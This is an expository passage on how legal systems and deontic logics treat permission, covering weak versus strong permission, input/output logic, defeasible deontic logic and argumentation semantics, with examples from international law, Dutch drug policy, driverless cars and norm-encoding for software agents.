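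In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The judges found unanimously that no rule specifically authorised it, and by eleven votes to three that there was no comprehensive and universal prohibition of the weapons as such. Under the *Lotus* principle, by which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, the second finding would have largely settled the question. The court instead examined the general law of armed conflict and concluded, on the president's casting vote, that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. It could not say definitively whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. For that case it applied neither a permissive nor a prohibitive default, which is possible for a court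 giving advice but not for a commander who must decide whether to launch a missile.

The court returned to the default in 2010, when it answered the General Assembly's question whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". The majority took this to mean whether international law prohibited the declaration. It found no prohibition and concluded, by ten votes to four, that the declaration did not violate international law. In von Wright's terms, this is a weak permission. The court expressly did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to independence, which would have been a strong permission.

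Judge Bruno Simma voted with the majority but criticised its reasoning as an "old, tired view of international law". He argued that the General Assembly had asked about accordance with international law, and that the absence of a prohibition does not show that the law approves of an act. The law might be deliberately silent or neutral, and its acceptance of an act could range from tolerated through permissible to desirable. His objection has force because states did treat the answer as support for Kosovo's independence, which the majority had been careful not to give. In the majority's defence, a court has to work with the rules that exist, and nobody had shown it a legal rule that distinguished between Simma's degrees of acceptance.

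### Toleration in the Netherlands

Dutch law has a practice called *gedogen*, or toleration, that falls between permission and enforced prohibition. The Opium Act forbids the possession and sale of cannabis. Under published guidelines, prosecutors normally take no action against an adult who has up to five grams, or against a coffee shop that sells such amounts, provided the shop does not advertise, sell hard drugs, cause a nuisance, admit minors or keep more than 500 grams in stock.

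This is toleration rather than permission, because the customer's act remains forbidden. It differs from ordinary non-enforcement, in which the police are too busy or never find out, because the authorities have decided in advance when they will not prosecute and have told the public. The toleration covers the shop's sales but not its supply. Outside a limited experiment with licensed growers, the shop has to buy its cannabis illegally.

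A single field with the values "permitted" and "forbidden" cannot represent this arrangement. A program needs one field for the legal status of the act and another for the official response to it. If it reads only the legal status, it will treat a tolerated coffee shop like a street dealer. If it infers the status from the response, it will classify the sale as lawful and may then advise the owner to sign a supply contract. Regimentation, which makes violations impossible, would end toleration because prosecutors would have no violations to overlook.

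### Tight and loose cultures

Social norms, rather than laws, govern most everyday acts, and psychologists have measured how strict these norms are in different countries. Gelfand and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. They call a culture "tight" if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviation, and "loose" if it has weak norms and tolerates more. Respondents rated six statements about their country, such as that others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. They also judged how appropriate twelve behaviours, such as singing, arguing or eating, would be in fifteen situations, including a library, a funeral and a public park.

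| Country | Tightness score |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | 12.3 |
| Singapore | 10.4 |
| Japan | 8.6 |
| China | 7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 6.9 |
| Germany (former West) | 6.5 |
| United States | 5.1 |
| Netherlands | 3.3 |
| Ukraine | 1.6 |

The low Dutch score is consistent with the Netherlands' official policy of toleration, but one country is weak evidence. The scores don't match the constitutional defaults. Germany's constitution protects a general freedom of action, which the United Kingdom has never written into a constitution, yet the two countries have similar scores.

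*Everyday Norms Have Become More Permissive over Time and Vary Across Cultures* (2025), a larger survey, reports ratings of 150 everyday norms by 25,422 people in 90 societies. Societies whose morality stresses care and liberty tended to be more permissive overall but stricter about behaviour that could harm or disturb others in a particular situation. Compared with ratings from about twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive in general but less permissive towards the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts. A model of a country's manners based on old data would therefore be too strict about some acts and too lax about others.

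Societies also differ in which responses to a breach they consider appropriate. *Perceptions of the Appropriate Response to Norm Violation in 57 Societies* (2021), a study of 22,863 participants, found that people rated gossip about violators as more appropriate in countries where they rated ostracism and physical confrontation as less appropriate. A visitor to such a country who sees no one object may wrongly conclude that nobody minds.

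None of these surveys measures a closing rule directly, because they ask only about acts chosen in advance and so leave no act unmentioned. A tight country may be stricter about novel acts, or it may just have more prohibitions. The surveys do show that what people allow depends on the setting in tight and loose countries alike. People in both allow more in a park than at a funeral, so a robot with a single default for each country would still behave badly in many situations.

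### One driverless car under two regimes

In *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014), the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith studied whether a company may put a driverless car on a public road when no statute mentions such cars. He began with the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited, then looked for prohibitions in the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, federal safety regulations and the vehicle codes of all fifty states.

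The Geneva Convention requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Smith thought that a car would probably satisfy this if a human could intervene. Federal standards contained no general obstacle, except possibly a rule about emergency flashers. State codes assumed a licensed human driver but usually did not forbid automated driving, although New York required drivers to keep one hand on the wheel. He concluded that automated driving was probably legal, but he was not certain because much depends on how old words such as "driver" and "prudent" apply to a situation their drafters had not considered.

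In Germany, the same lack of an explicit rule led to the opposite result. The Road Traffic Act requires motor vehicles to be officially admitted before anyone operates them on public roads, and admission depends on technical approval. If the approval rules are written for cars with human drivers, a driverless car cannot be approved, even if no other law prohibits it. Companies that wanted to test such cars had to ask for exemptions. American manufacturers, by contrast, certify their own new models as meeting federal standards, without waiting for an agency's approval.

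The default for cars is different in Germany because German law prohibits a vehicle until it is approved, a technique known as prohibition subject to permission. The United States uses this technique for drivers, who need a licence, but not for new car models. The general maxim does not explain the difference, since German citizens have at least as strong a claim to general liberty as Texans do.

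Germany and Texas have since passed laws that explicitly address driverless vehicles. A 2021 amendment to the German Road Traffic Act lets cars drive without a human driver in approved operating areas, if the model has an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and a person supervises the vehicle remotely and can switch the system off. In 2017 Texas expressly permitted automated vehicles, with or without a human on board, if they can obey traffic law and meet conditions such as insurance. In 2025 it added a rule that, as in Germany, requires official approval before driverless operation, but only for companies that carry passengers or goods commercially.

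### The default as a function

A program can represent this variety by computing the default instead of storing a single value. The function takes an addressee, a domain and a kind of act, and returns the closure that applies. The jurisdiction and the date determine which version of the table the program loads. A much simplified table for Germany might look like this:

| Row | Addressee | Domain | Kind of act | Default |
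|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company or public body | Personal data | Any processing | Prohibitive |
| 2 | Anyone | Road traffic | Operating a motor vehicle on a public road | Prohibitive |
| 3 | Public body | Any | Interfering with a person's rights | Prohibitive |
| 4 | Public body | Any | Anything else | Refer to a lawyer |
| 5 | Private person or company | Any | Anything else | Permissive |

If a German company owns the delivery robot from the earlier example, the robot may ask a passer-by to hold a door, because only row 5 matches. If it photographs the doorstep and stores the picture with the customer's name, row 1 matches, and the company needs one of the six grounds in the GDPR. If a city council owns the robot, the request at the door falls under row 4, which has no automatic answer because lawyers may disagree about how much freedom a public body has in trivial matters.

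One act can match several rows. A robot that films the street while driving falls under rows 1 and 2, and a vehicle licence does not provide a legal ground for filming. The program should therefore collect every specific row that matches, use an "anything else" row only if there is none, and allow the act only if it passes the test in every selected row. If the program stopped at the first match, its answer would depend on the order of the rows.

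The hardest part is deciding which row an act belongs to, as with the loudspeaker in the mosque. For a delivery robot, this can mean deciding whether it is a motor vehicle. German registration rules apply only to motor vehicles built to go faster than six kilometres an hour, so whether they cover the robot can depend on a speed limiter.

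## Why is an explicit permission more than a missing prohibition?

The last row of the German table lets a private company do anything that no other row restricts. Under such a permissive default, a written permission for the company's robot to use a lift matters only if someone bans robots from lifts, now or later. The robot then needs what von Wright called a strong permission, because a weak one disappears as soon as there is a ban. The best-known system of deontic logic cannot express this distinction.

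### Permission in standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic treats obligation as a kind of necessity. Imagine all the ways things could go if everyone met every obligation, which logicians call ideal worlds. An act is obligatory if it happens in all of them, forbidden if it happens in none, and permitted if it happens in at least one. "Permitted" therefore means the same as "not forbidden", as in the definition ¬O¬p. The system also has these consequences, which will cause trouble later:

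- Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- If p is obligatory and p logically implies q, then q is obligatory.
- Every tautology is obligatory, since it is true in every world.

Suppose a street sign reads "No parking" and a smaller sign below it reads "Parking permitted at weekends". Drivers take the second as an exception to the first. In standard deontic logic, the first becomes O¬p, the second becomes ¬O¬p at weekends, and on Saturday they contradict each other. A programmer could rewrite the ban as "No parking from Monday to Friday", but then the smaller sign would be redundant and the program would keep no record that anyone had decided to allow weekend parking.

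Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, avoid this by separating norms from the obligations and permissions that result from applying them. Two norms can conflict, as the signs do, while both remain in force. Anyone applying them has to settle the conflict before concluding what a driver may do on Saturday, and if nothing shows which norm prevails, neither conclusion follows.

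As von Wright objected, the definition also hides whether anyone made a decision. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* gives the example of a child whom nobody has forbidden to smoke. The child can't plausibly claim that somebody has permitted it. The parents could forbid smoking tomorrow without going back on anything they had said. But if they had told the child, "You may smoke when you are eighteen", they would break their word by banning it on the eighteenth birthday.

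### Is one notion enough?

Von Wright was cautious about how far an explicit permission differs from a missing prohibition. In *The Analysis of Norms*, he gave prohibition no symbol because "must not" can be defined by "ought". He kept a separate symbol for permission because he thought it debatable whether "may" can be defined by "must not". He also considered the idea that an authority who permits an act promises not to interfere with it. Permission would then reduce to obligation, but the obligation would bind the authority rather than the person permitted to act.

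In *Directives and Norms* (1968), the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross disputed von Wright's view that permission is more than a negated obligation. He thought a permission guides conduct only if it makes an exception to some obligation, so one can always read it as denying that obligation in the excepted cases.

Mīmāṃsā, an Indian school of philosophy that interprets the commands of the Vedas, also ties permission to exceptions. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi describe its theory in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). For Mīmāṃsā authors, a permission always presupposes a more general prohibition or a duty to refrain. If a text permits a Brahmin in distress to sell goods, they infer that a Brahmin in normal circumstances must not sell them. The chapter compares this to a doctor who tells a patient recovering from a heart attack, "You are permitted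 to run 2km per day." The patient could run any distance before the heart attack, and the permission makes sense only because the illness ended that freedom. Acts that no text commands, prohibits or permits fall outside the norms.

The same chapter retells a story Alchourrón used, in which the new chief of a tribe of hunters permits hunting on certain days and forbids nothing on the others. The tribe is dissatisfied because it expected him to change something. One moral is that norms which only permit have little practical use, but Alchourrón concluded that they can matter when norms have more than one source. If the chief's deputy can also make rules, the chief's permission can prevent the deputy from banning hunting on the days it covers.

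A follower of Ross could reply that the chief has then prohibited his deputy from issuing such a ban, so the permission can still be defined in terms of prohibitions. This may be right, but that prohibition covers a different act by a different person, so a complete list of what hunters must not do would leave it out. Whoever encodes the tribe's rules therefore has to store something besides the prohibitions on hunting, whichever side is right about the definition.

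Philosophers still disagree about whether permission is just the absence of prohibition. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) revisits the question and adds a related worry that a bare permission may not amount to a full permission in a social setting. For example, permission to use a lift is of little use to a robot if the doorman is free to block the door.

### Norms as a machine

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed input/output logic for reasoning about conditional norms. The logic takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), which means "if a is the case, x is obligatory". A prohibition of x has the form (a, ¬x). An order such as "file the form" is neither true nor false, so the logic does not treat the pairs as statements that could be true in some world.

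The simplest version works in three steps:

1. Take the facts and everything that follows from them logically.
2. Collect the x of every norm whose condition a is among them.
3. Add everything that follows logically from what was collected.

If G is the set of norms, out(G) is the set of all pairs (a, x) where input a produces output x. Stronger versions can reason by cases. Suppose one norm requires employees to file a tax form, another requires the self-employed to file one, and the program's only information about Alice is that she is one or the other. The simplest version outputs nothing about her because it can't establish either condition, while a version that reasons by cases outputs that she must file. Other versions feed obligations back in as if they were facts, so one norm can trigger another.

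Makinson and van der Torre used this machinery to define three kinds of permission in *Permission from an Input/Output Perspective* (2003). Besides G, which now contains only obligations and prohibitions, they needed a set P of explicit permissions, also written as pairs.

- **Negative permission:** x is permitted in situation a if (a, ¬x) is not in out(G).
- **Static positive permission:** x is permitted in situation a if (a, x) is in out(G) after adding at most one permission from P, treated for the moment as an obligation.
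- **Dynamic positive permission:** x is permitted in situation a if adding the prohibition (a, ¬x) to G would forbid something that has static permission in some possible situation.

Negative permission is von Wright's weak permission. Static permission is the usual formal version of strong permission, because it is derived from something stated in the norms. Dynamic permission formalises the hunters' protection against the deputy.

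### Tax forms and voting

A small code about taxes and votes, adapted from their example, shows how the definitions differ. G contains one obligation, that employed people must file a tax form. P contains one permission, that adults may vote. The answers below use the simplest version of the logic.

| Situation | Act | Negative | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | Not filing | No | No | No |
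| Employed | Filing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult | Voting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employed adult | Filing and voting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employed | Voting | Yes | **No** | **Yes** |
| Not employed | Filing | Yes | No | No |
| Under age | Voting | Yes | No | No |
| Adult | Not voting | Yes | No | No |

Negative permission covers everything except an employed person's failure to file. It even covers voting by children, because the code does not forbid it. Static permission is narrower. It covers filing and voting together for an employed adult, because it can combine obligations with one explicit permission.

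The row about voting while employed shows the difference between static and dynamic permission. A sixteen-year-old can have a job, so being employed does not imply being an adult, and the code gives no static permission to vote just because someone is employed. But a new norm forbidding employed people to vote would stop employed adults from voting, which the code permits them to do. Voting while employed therefore has dynamic permission.

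Dynamic permission does not help the sixteen-year-old at the polling station. A norm forbidding employed people under eighteen to vote would conflict with nothing, so the dynamic permission no longer holds in her more specific situation. An agent that treated "dynamically permitted" as permission to act could therefore go wrong. Dynamic permission is useful for testing proposed prohibitions, which makes it more useful to a legislator than to a voter.

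In the last row, adults may vote, but the code would still let a legislature make voting compulsory, as Luxembourg does. Protecting the choice of whether to vote would require a separate permission to abstain.

Static permission uses only one explicit permission at a time because combining them can permit too much. If Alice may drink and may drive, it does not follow that she may drink and drive. This limit is sometimes too strict. Jörg Hansen has argued that permissions should combine when they are jointly consistent with the obligations, which would let Alice drink and take a taxi if each is permitted.

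### Permissions across sixteen logics

Input/output logic has since grown into a family of logics. In *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2024) studied negative and static permission, which they call weak and strong, in sixteen of them. Eight of the sixteen check that what they combine is consistent, which the original logics did not do. One of these eight is new and also allows a form of reasoning by cases.

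A definition of permission does not give a program a way to derive permissions step by step. Olszewski and colleagues obtained derivation rules for strong permission by taking each rule for obligations and changing one premise and the conclusion to permissions. For example, an obligation to file and a permission to vote in the same situation yield a permission to file and vote. The rules produce only strong permissions that the definition grants, and for seven of the sixteen logics, Olszewski and colleagues proved that the rules produce all of them. The proof requires that any derivation can be rewritten to use each stored norm only once, because using a permission twice would create two permissive premises, which the rules cannot combine. They left out dynamic permission because the methods from 2003 no longer work in logics with a consistency check.

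They also showed that if the obligations and permissions are coherent with each other, everything obligatory is strongly permitted, and everything strongly permitted is weakly permitted. A logic that derives more obligations from the same norms yields more strong permissions but fewer weak ones. Strengthening an agent's reasoning without changing its norms may therefore let the agent justify more acts by citing a norm, but leave fewer acts open to it under a permissive default.

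Some inferences that are safe for obligations are unsafe for permissions. Suppose a doctor permits a patient to take two medicines together, and the first is dangerous without the second. In a logic that adds all the consequences of its output, the patient also gets permission to take the first medicine alone. Olszewski and colleagues advise against this inference when the parts of a permission belong together.

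Their treatment of exceptions shows most plainly why weak permission can't replace strong permission. They call an act obligatory with exceptions if the norms make it obligatory and no strong permission allows the opposite. Under this definition, a general parking ban lapses at weekends if an explicit norm permits weekend parking. If the definition used weak permission instead, no obligation would ever lapse, because an act is weakly permitted only if the norms do not forbid it.

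The effect of a permission also depends on the logic. In the original logics, a contradiction in the output implies everything. On Saturday, the parking ban and the weekend permission would contradict each other, so every act would count as strongly permitted and every other obligation would lapse until Monday. The simplest of the newer logics blocks the contradiction, so only the parking ban lapses.

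### "You may work or relax"

Permission also behaves unexpectedly with the word "or". Von Wright observed that someone who says "you may work or relax" normally permits the other person to work and also permits them to relax, leaving the choice open. Logicians call this free choice permission and write it as:

P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq)

Standard deontic logic does not contain this principle. If a person relaxes in some ideal world, then "works or relaxes" is true in that world, even if the person works in no ideal world. Governatori and Rotolo show how adding the principle leads to unacceptable conclusions. Let p stand for "the diner pays the bill" and q for "the diner steals the cutlery".

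1. Op: the diner must pay. This is the only assumption.
2. O(p ∨ q): paying implies paying or stealing, so "pay or steal" is obligatory too.
3. ¬O¬(p ∨ q): nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
4. P(p ∨ q): this is line 3 rewritten with the definition of permission.
5. Pp ∧ Pq: free choice splits the permission.
6. Pq: the diner may steal the cutlery.

The argument holds for any q, so if anything is obligatory, everything is permitted. If q is "the diner does not pay", line 6 contradicts line 1, so nothing can be obligatory. But standard deontic logic makes every tautology obligatory, so adding free choice makes the system inconsistent even with no norms written.

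Giving strong permission its own symbol, without defining it in terms of obligation, does not solve the problem. If a permission to pay implies a permission to pay or steal, free choice still turns it into a permission to steal. To avoid this, one must either stop permissions from extending to logically weaker statements, as Governatori and Rotolo do, or change the underlying logic of "or".

They also restrict free choice itself, because it fails in some ordinary cases. Etiquette lets a dinner guest eat or talk, but forbids talking while eating. With unrestricted free choice, a guest who has started to eat would be both permitted and forbidden to talk. Their replacement consists of two rules about strong permission:

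- If "p or q" is strongly permitted and p is forbidden, then q is strongly permitted.
- If "p or q" is strongly permitted and neither p nor q is forbidden, then each is strongly permitted.

The guest who is eating is forbidden to talk, so the first rule yields a strong permission to eat but none to talk. The rules also help when a permission has further consequences. In another of their examples, an online shop lets customers whose clothes do not fit either exchange them or keep them with a partial refund. A customer who chooses the exchange can't have the refund. The first rule then yields an explicit permission to exchange, which triggers a duty to return the item in its original packaging.

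The repair requires a program to keep weak and strong permission apart, because if "not forbidden" meant "permitted", the second rule would reduce to "permitted acts are permitted". The program must also stop inferring a strong permission of "p or q" from a strong permission of p. Even then, a limited explosion remains, in which one harmless-looking sentence turns every weak permission into a strong one. Suppose the norms include "you may park here or not". This permits a tautology, which is logically equivalent to "you sing, or you park here or not". If singing is not forbidden, the second rule makes it strongly permitted, and the same argument works for any other act that is not forbidden.

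Governatori and Rotolo suggest blocking this with an axiom that no tautology is strongly permitted. They consider this better than the alternative, which is to stop treating logically equivalent sentences alike. A rival theory by Nicholas Asher and Daniel Bonevac takes the alternative. It counts an act as permitted if doing it normally brings no sanction. The theory avoids the original explosion, but two logically equivalent descriptions of an act can have different statuses.

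### What to store and what to compute

A designer who needs only weak permission can store only obligations and prohibitions. The program must then check every norm that might apply before it permits an act, and any new norm or fact can change its answer.

Strong permission requires a separate set of permissions, each stored with its conditions and preferably the name of whoever granted it. When a request comes in, the program tries to derive the act from the obligations alone, and then from the obligations plus one permission at a time. With 100 stored permissions, this takes at most 101 attempts. If an attempt succeeds, its derivation can be given as the explanation for the decision.

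A permission containing "or" is safer to store as separate permissions. "You may send the report by email or by post" becomes one permission for email and one for post, plus a prohibition on using both if the sender does not want duplicates. An optional act likewise needs one permission to do it and another to refrain, which avoids the problem with "park here or not".

Dynamic permission needs no extra storage, but the program has to compute it when someone changes the norms, not when the agent is about to act. Suppose Karli has told her agent it may share her prescriptions with her husband, and an administrator later proposes banning the agent from revealing any medical information to patients' relatives. The program adds the ban provisionally, derives that the agent may not show the prescriptions to the husband, and finds that this conflicts with Karli's permission. It can then alert the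 administrator before the ban takes effect. Whether the permission or the ban should prevail depends on their relative authority, which the definition of dynamic permission does not settle. If Karli had given no explicit permission and the agent had shared the prescriptions under a permissive default, the program would have accepted the same ban without a warning.

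## How does a machine handle permissions that are exceptions to prohibitions?

In defeasible deontic logic, a programmer can rank conflicting norms, such as Karli's permission and the administrator's ban, so that a program can apply the ranking. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion holds unless a contrary rule blocks or outranks it. Governatori and colleagues extended an existing logic of this kind to derive permissions as well as obligations.

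### Three types of rule

A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which lists pairs of rules and states which rule in each pair is stronger. Every rule has conditions and a conclusion, and there are three types:

- An obligation rule makes its conclusion obligatory. For example, a customer who places an order must pay. Prohibitions are obligation rules too.
- A permission rule makes its conclusion permitted. If the seller already owes the customer the same amount, the customer may leave the order unpaid.
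- A defeater blocks a contrary conclusion but establishes nothing itself. A premium customer's special order can block the duty to pay within seven days without creating any other duty.

To prove that an act is obligatory, a program has to:

1. find an obligation rule for the act whose conditions all hold;
2. collect every rule, of any type, that supports the opposite;
3. discard the opposing rules whose conditions do not hold;
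4. find, for each opposing rule that is left, an applicable rule for the act that outranks it. Only an obligation rule can outrank a permission rule or a defeater in this step.

To prove a strong permission, the program starts from a permission rule. It then has to deal only with rules that oblige the agent to do the opposite, because a permission to act does not conflict with a permission to refrain.

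The logic also defines how to refute an obligation, which means showing that no proof of it exists. Either every rule for the obligation must fail, or there must be an applicable rule for the opposite that nothing outranks. An unsuccessful search for a proof is not enough. For example, if the only rule for an obligation has that same obligation as its condition, the program loops and can neither prove nor refute the obligation.

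An act is weakly permitted if the program has refuted its prohibition. Governatori and colleagues proved that if the facts are consistent and the ranking has no cycles, no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and strong permission implies weak permission. In their logic, an obligation to pay implies only a weak permission to pay, whereas in input/output logic it also implies a strong one.

### Lending money with and without a licence

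Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. Governatori and colleagues encode it as two rules and a ranking:

- r₁: ⇒O ¬CreditActivity ⊗ 2000CivilPenaltyUnits
- r₂: CreditLicence ⇒P CreditActivity
- r₂ > r₁

The first rule has no conditions, so it forbids everyone from engaging in credit activity. The sign ⊗ means that whoever violates this prohibition must pay a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. The rule leaves out the section's criminal penalty. The second rule permits credit activity to anyone with a licence, and the last line makes the permission stronger than the prohibition.

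Suppose Mia lends money to consumers without a licence. The only rule in her favour is r₂, which the program discards because she has no licence, and the program therefore proves the prohibition. Mia has neither a strong nor a weak permission to lend, so she owes the penalty for lending.

Once Mia obtains a licence, rule r₂ applies. No obligation rule outranks it, so the program refutes the prohibition, which removes the penalty and makes lending weakly permitted. The program can also prove a strong permission, because r₂ outranks the only rule against lending.

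The table shows what happens if the programmer ranks the two rules differently.

| Licence | Stronger rule | Forbidden | Strongly permitted | Weakly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Permission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Neither | No | **No** | Yes |
| Yes | Prohibition | Yes | No | No |

If the programmer forgets the ranking, the result is the one in the third row. The licence still lifts the ban, but Mia has only a weak permission, so a rule that lets people advertise loans when they have explicit permission to lend would not apply to her.

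Under the formal definition, an obligation counts as violated unless the facts record that the person fulfilled it. If the only fact recorded about a man is that he has no licence, the program will return that he owes 2,000 penalty units, even if he does not lend money. Someone has to enter the fact that he does not lend money to prevent this error.

### Why an exception should not be an obligation

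A programmer whose language has only obligation rules may try to write exceptions as obligations. Governatori and colleagues show why this fails, using a norm that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. Written this way, the norm becomes one rule that forbids drivers to make a U-turn at the lights and another that obliges them to make one if the sign is there, although the norm only permits it.

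If the second rule is stronger, every driver who reaches the sign has to turn round. If neither rule is stronger, they cancel out and the U-turn is only weakly permitted, as though nobody had put up a sign. If the prohibition is stronger, the sign has no effect. So no ranking captures the sign's meaning, an explicit permission to turn that leaves drivers free to go straight on.

A permission rule that outranks the prohibition gives the right result, and so does a defeater. Both lift the ban without requiring anyone to turn. Governatori and colleagues also discuss a ban on private cars on polluted weekends, with an exception for emergencies. A defeater would only lift the ban, while a permission rule would also yield an explicit permission to drive, which can satisfy the conditions of further rules. They add that a small change to the definitions would let defeaters produce strong permissions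 too. The main remaining difference would be that only permission rules can contain ordered lists.

### Ordered lists of obligations and permissions

Suppose a contract requires a customer to pay an invoice within seven days, failing that to pay 5% interest, and failing that to pay 10%. If a programmer writes these as three separate rules, a customer who pays 10% has violated two of them, although the contract provided for this case. An ordered chain puts the three obligations into one rule, and each later one takes effect when the customer violates the one before it. The customer who pays 10% complies with the rule as a whole, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time.

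Permissions can form a chain too. Nobody can violate a permission, so the program moves to the next one when it refutes the current one, for instance because a prohibition blocks that permission. In an Italian example from Governatori and colleagues, a public employer may depart from equal treatment to hire a disabled man or, as a second choice, a woman without a disability. If the law forbids hiring the man because he was convicted of belonging to the mafia, the second permission takes effect.

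Their example from American copyright law fits less well. The statute lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages instead of actual damages, and they encode this as a chain with actual damages first. But under their definitions, the second permission takes effect only if the first fails, so an owner entitled to actual damages would lose the choice the statute gives her. Two separate permissions, with a prohibition on taking both, would preserve that choice.

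### How long the reasoning takes

Governatori and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds every obligation and permission that a theory proves or refutes, and that its running time is proportional to the theory's size. They measure size as the number of rules plus the number of times that basic statements, such as "Mia has a licence", occur. Doubling the size of the rulebook therefore roughly doubles the running time.

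Each time the algorithm settles a statement, it simplifies the rules by deleting that statement from the conditions it satisfies and removing rules that can no longer apply. Each deletion leaves less to process, so the total work stays within a fixed multiple of the size of the original input. The algorithm can read weak permissions off the list of refuted prohibitions without further search.

The result covers rules made of basic statements and their negations, without variables and without "or". A rule about all licensed lenders therefore needs a separate copy for each lender, and a rule about pairs of lenders and borrowers needs a million copies if there are 1,000 of each. The measure of size leaves out the ranking, which can be much longer than the rulebook because 1,000 rules form 499,500 pairs. The proof assumes the program can look up or change any entry in constant time.

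### When two equal norms conflict

Rankings are often incomplete. In another example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another requires entry in an emergency, and neither is ranked above the other. Both rules apply to an ambulance on an emergency call, so the program can prove neither the prohibition nor the duty to enter. This logic is cautious, or "sceptical", so it refutes both, and entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

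This is a poor answer for an agent because, under a permissive default, the ambulance's software gets the same result as if no norm mentioned parks or emergencies, even though entering the park and staying outside each violate a norm. If staying outside saves fuel, the software could leave a patient waiting and log the decision as permitted.

The new obligation also gives the ambulance more freedom. Before the emergency rule, the ambulance had to stay out, and now it may enter or stay out. Anyone who can add an obligation of the same rank as a prohibition can cancel the prohibition this way. For example, if a company forbids its office agent to send a file, and a user's instructions have the same rank as company policy, the user can lift the ban by ordering the agent to send it.

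A program may refute a prohibition because its conditions do not hold, because a permission or defeater blocks it, or because an opposing obligation blocks it. The label "weakly permitted" does not distinguish these cases, but the program can store the reason from the proof with the answer. An agent could then go ahead if no prohibition applies or an exception covers the act, and ask a person if two obligations conflict. In an ambulance there is no time to ask, so somebody has to rank the agent's norms beforehand.

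When equal norms conflict over an act, there is a case for judges treating both the act and its omission as permitted. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins consider this answer and two alternatives, that neither is permitted or that there is a gap. They reject the view that neither is permitted because it would make every option illegal, which is hard to reconcile with a legal system that has principles for resolving conflicts. They reject the gap because a judge generally cannot refuse to decide.

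A judge may need to know whether an act is permitted even when nobody is on trial for it, because other norms can depend on the answer. Governatori and Mullins illustrate this with three tax rules. The first requires anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year to pay Italian tax on their worldwide income. The second exempts people covered by a tax treaty. Under the third, anyone exempt for another reason who chooses not to pay must declare where they do pay. The first rule does not cover someone who stayed for only 100 days, so she has a weak permission not to pay, and this permission triggers the duty to declare.

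A conflict can trigger further duties in the same way. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) discusses the Sea-Watch 3, a rescue ship that Italy banned in 2019 from rescuing migrants near its coast. Maritime law required ships to assist vessels in distress. In Governatori's encoding, it also required a ship to alert the authorities and keep clear if the ship was permitted not to assist. Suppose that neither the ban nor the duty to assist prevails, and that the ship alerts the authorities but stays. If the conflict produces a weak permission not to assist, the ship has violated its duty to keep clear; otherwise, it has violated nothing.

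Deriving the weak permission almost decides the conflict against rescue, because a ship that has to keep clear cannot rescue anyone. The ship would have a duty to leave only because nobody had settled whether it had a duty to rescue. In the actual case, an Italian court held that maritime law prevailed.

### Three semantics that cannot derive the permission

A semantics, in this context, is a precise definition of which conclusions follow from a set of rules. Governatori proved that three widely used ones do not produce weak permissions when obligations conflict:

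- Well-founded semantics, which programmers use for logic programs, marks each statement as true, false or undefined, and leaves it undefined if settling it would take a guess.
- Grounded semantics deals with arguments that attack one another. It accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then those that the accepted arguments defend, and continues until it can add no more.
- Stable semantics looks for sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks and attack every argument outside the set. Its sceptical version accepts only conclusions that appear in every such set.

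The counterexample needs only two rules. Applied to the park, one requires the ambulance to enter and the other requires it to stay out. Each duty attacks the other duty and the weak permission to do the opposite, so the duty to enter attacks both the duty to stay out and the weak permission to stay out.

Grounded semantics starts from arguments that nothing attacks. Each of these arguments is attacked, so the program accepts none of them. Stable semantics gives two sets, one containing the duty and the weak permission to enter, and the other containing the duty and the weak permission to stay out. Neither permission is in both sets, so the sceptical version accepts neither. For well-founded semantics, the programmer has to write each duty as holding unless the other does, because stating both outright would make the program inconsistent. Both duties and both weak permissions are then undefined.

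The program therefore does not derive a prohibition on entering, but it also cannot conclude that entering is not forbidden. Governatori concludes that systems built on these semantics cannot properly model deontic reasoning. This objection is fair for a judge who has to decide whether the Sea-Watch 3 should have left. For an agent, "undefined" may be the safer answer because its software will not treat it as "permitted".

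### A semantics that accepts weak permissions

A year later, Governatori and Rotolo's *Deontic Argumentation* proposed a semantics that does produce weak permissions under conflict. It uses two kinds of argument. Natural arguments start from facts and rules, while imaginary arguments are weak permissions that the program assumes at the start for every act and every omission. The program then works in rounds, keeping separate lists of accepted and rejected arguments.

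The program rejects a natural argument if another argument attacks it and the program has accepted all the attacking argument's premises. It doesn't need to have accepted the attacking argument itself, so two equal obligations can eliminate each other. The program accepts an imaginary argument once it has rejected every argument for the contrary obligation. In the two-rule park example, the program rejects both obligations in the first round and accepts both weak permissions in the second.

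Governatori and Rotolo work through a longer example with abstract letters. It can be retold by adding three rules to the park:

- An ambulance that must enter the park must use its siren.
- Ambulances must keep their sirens off.
- An ambulance that is weakly permitted to enter must radio the park keeper.

| Conclusion | Grounded semantics | New semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Must enter | No | No |
| Must stay out | No | No |
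| Weakly permitted to enter | No | **Yes** |
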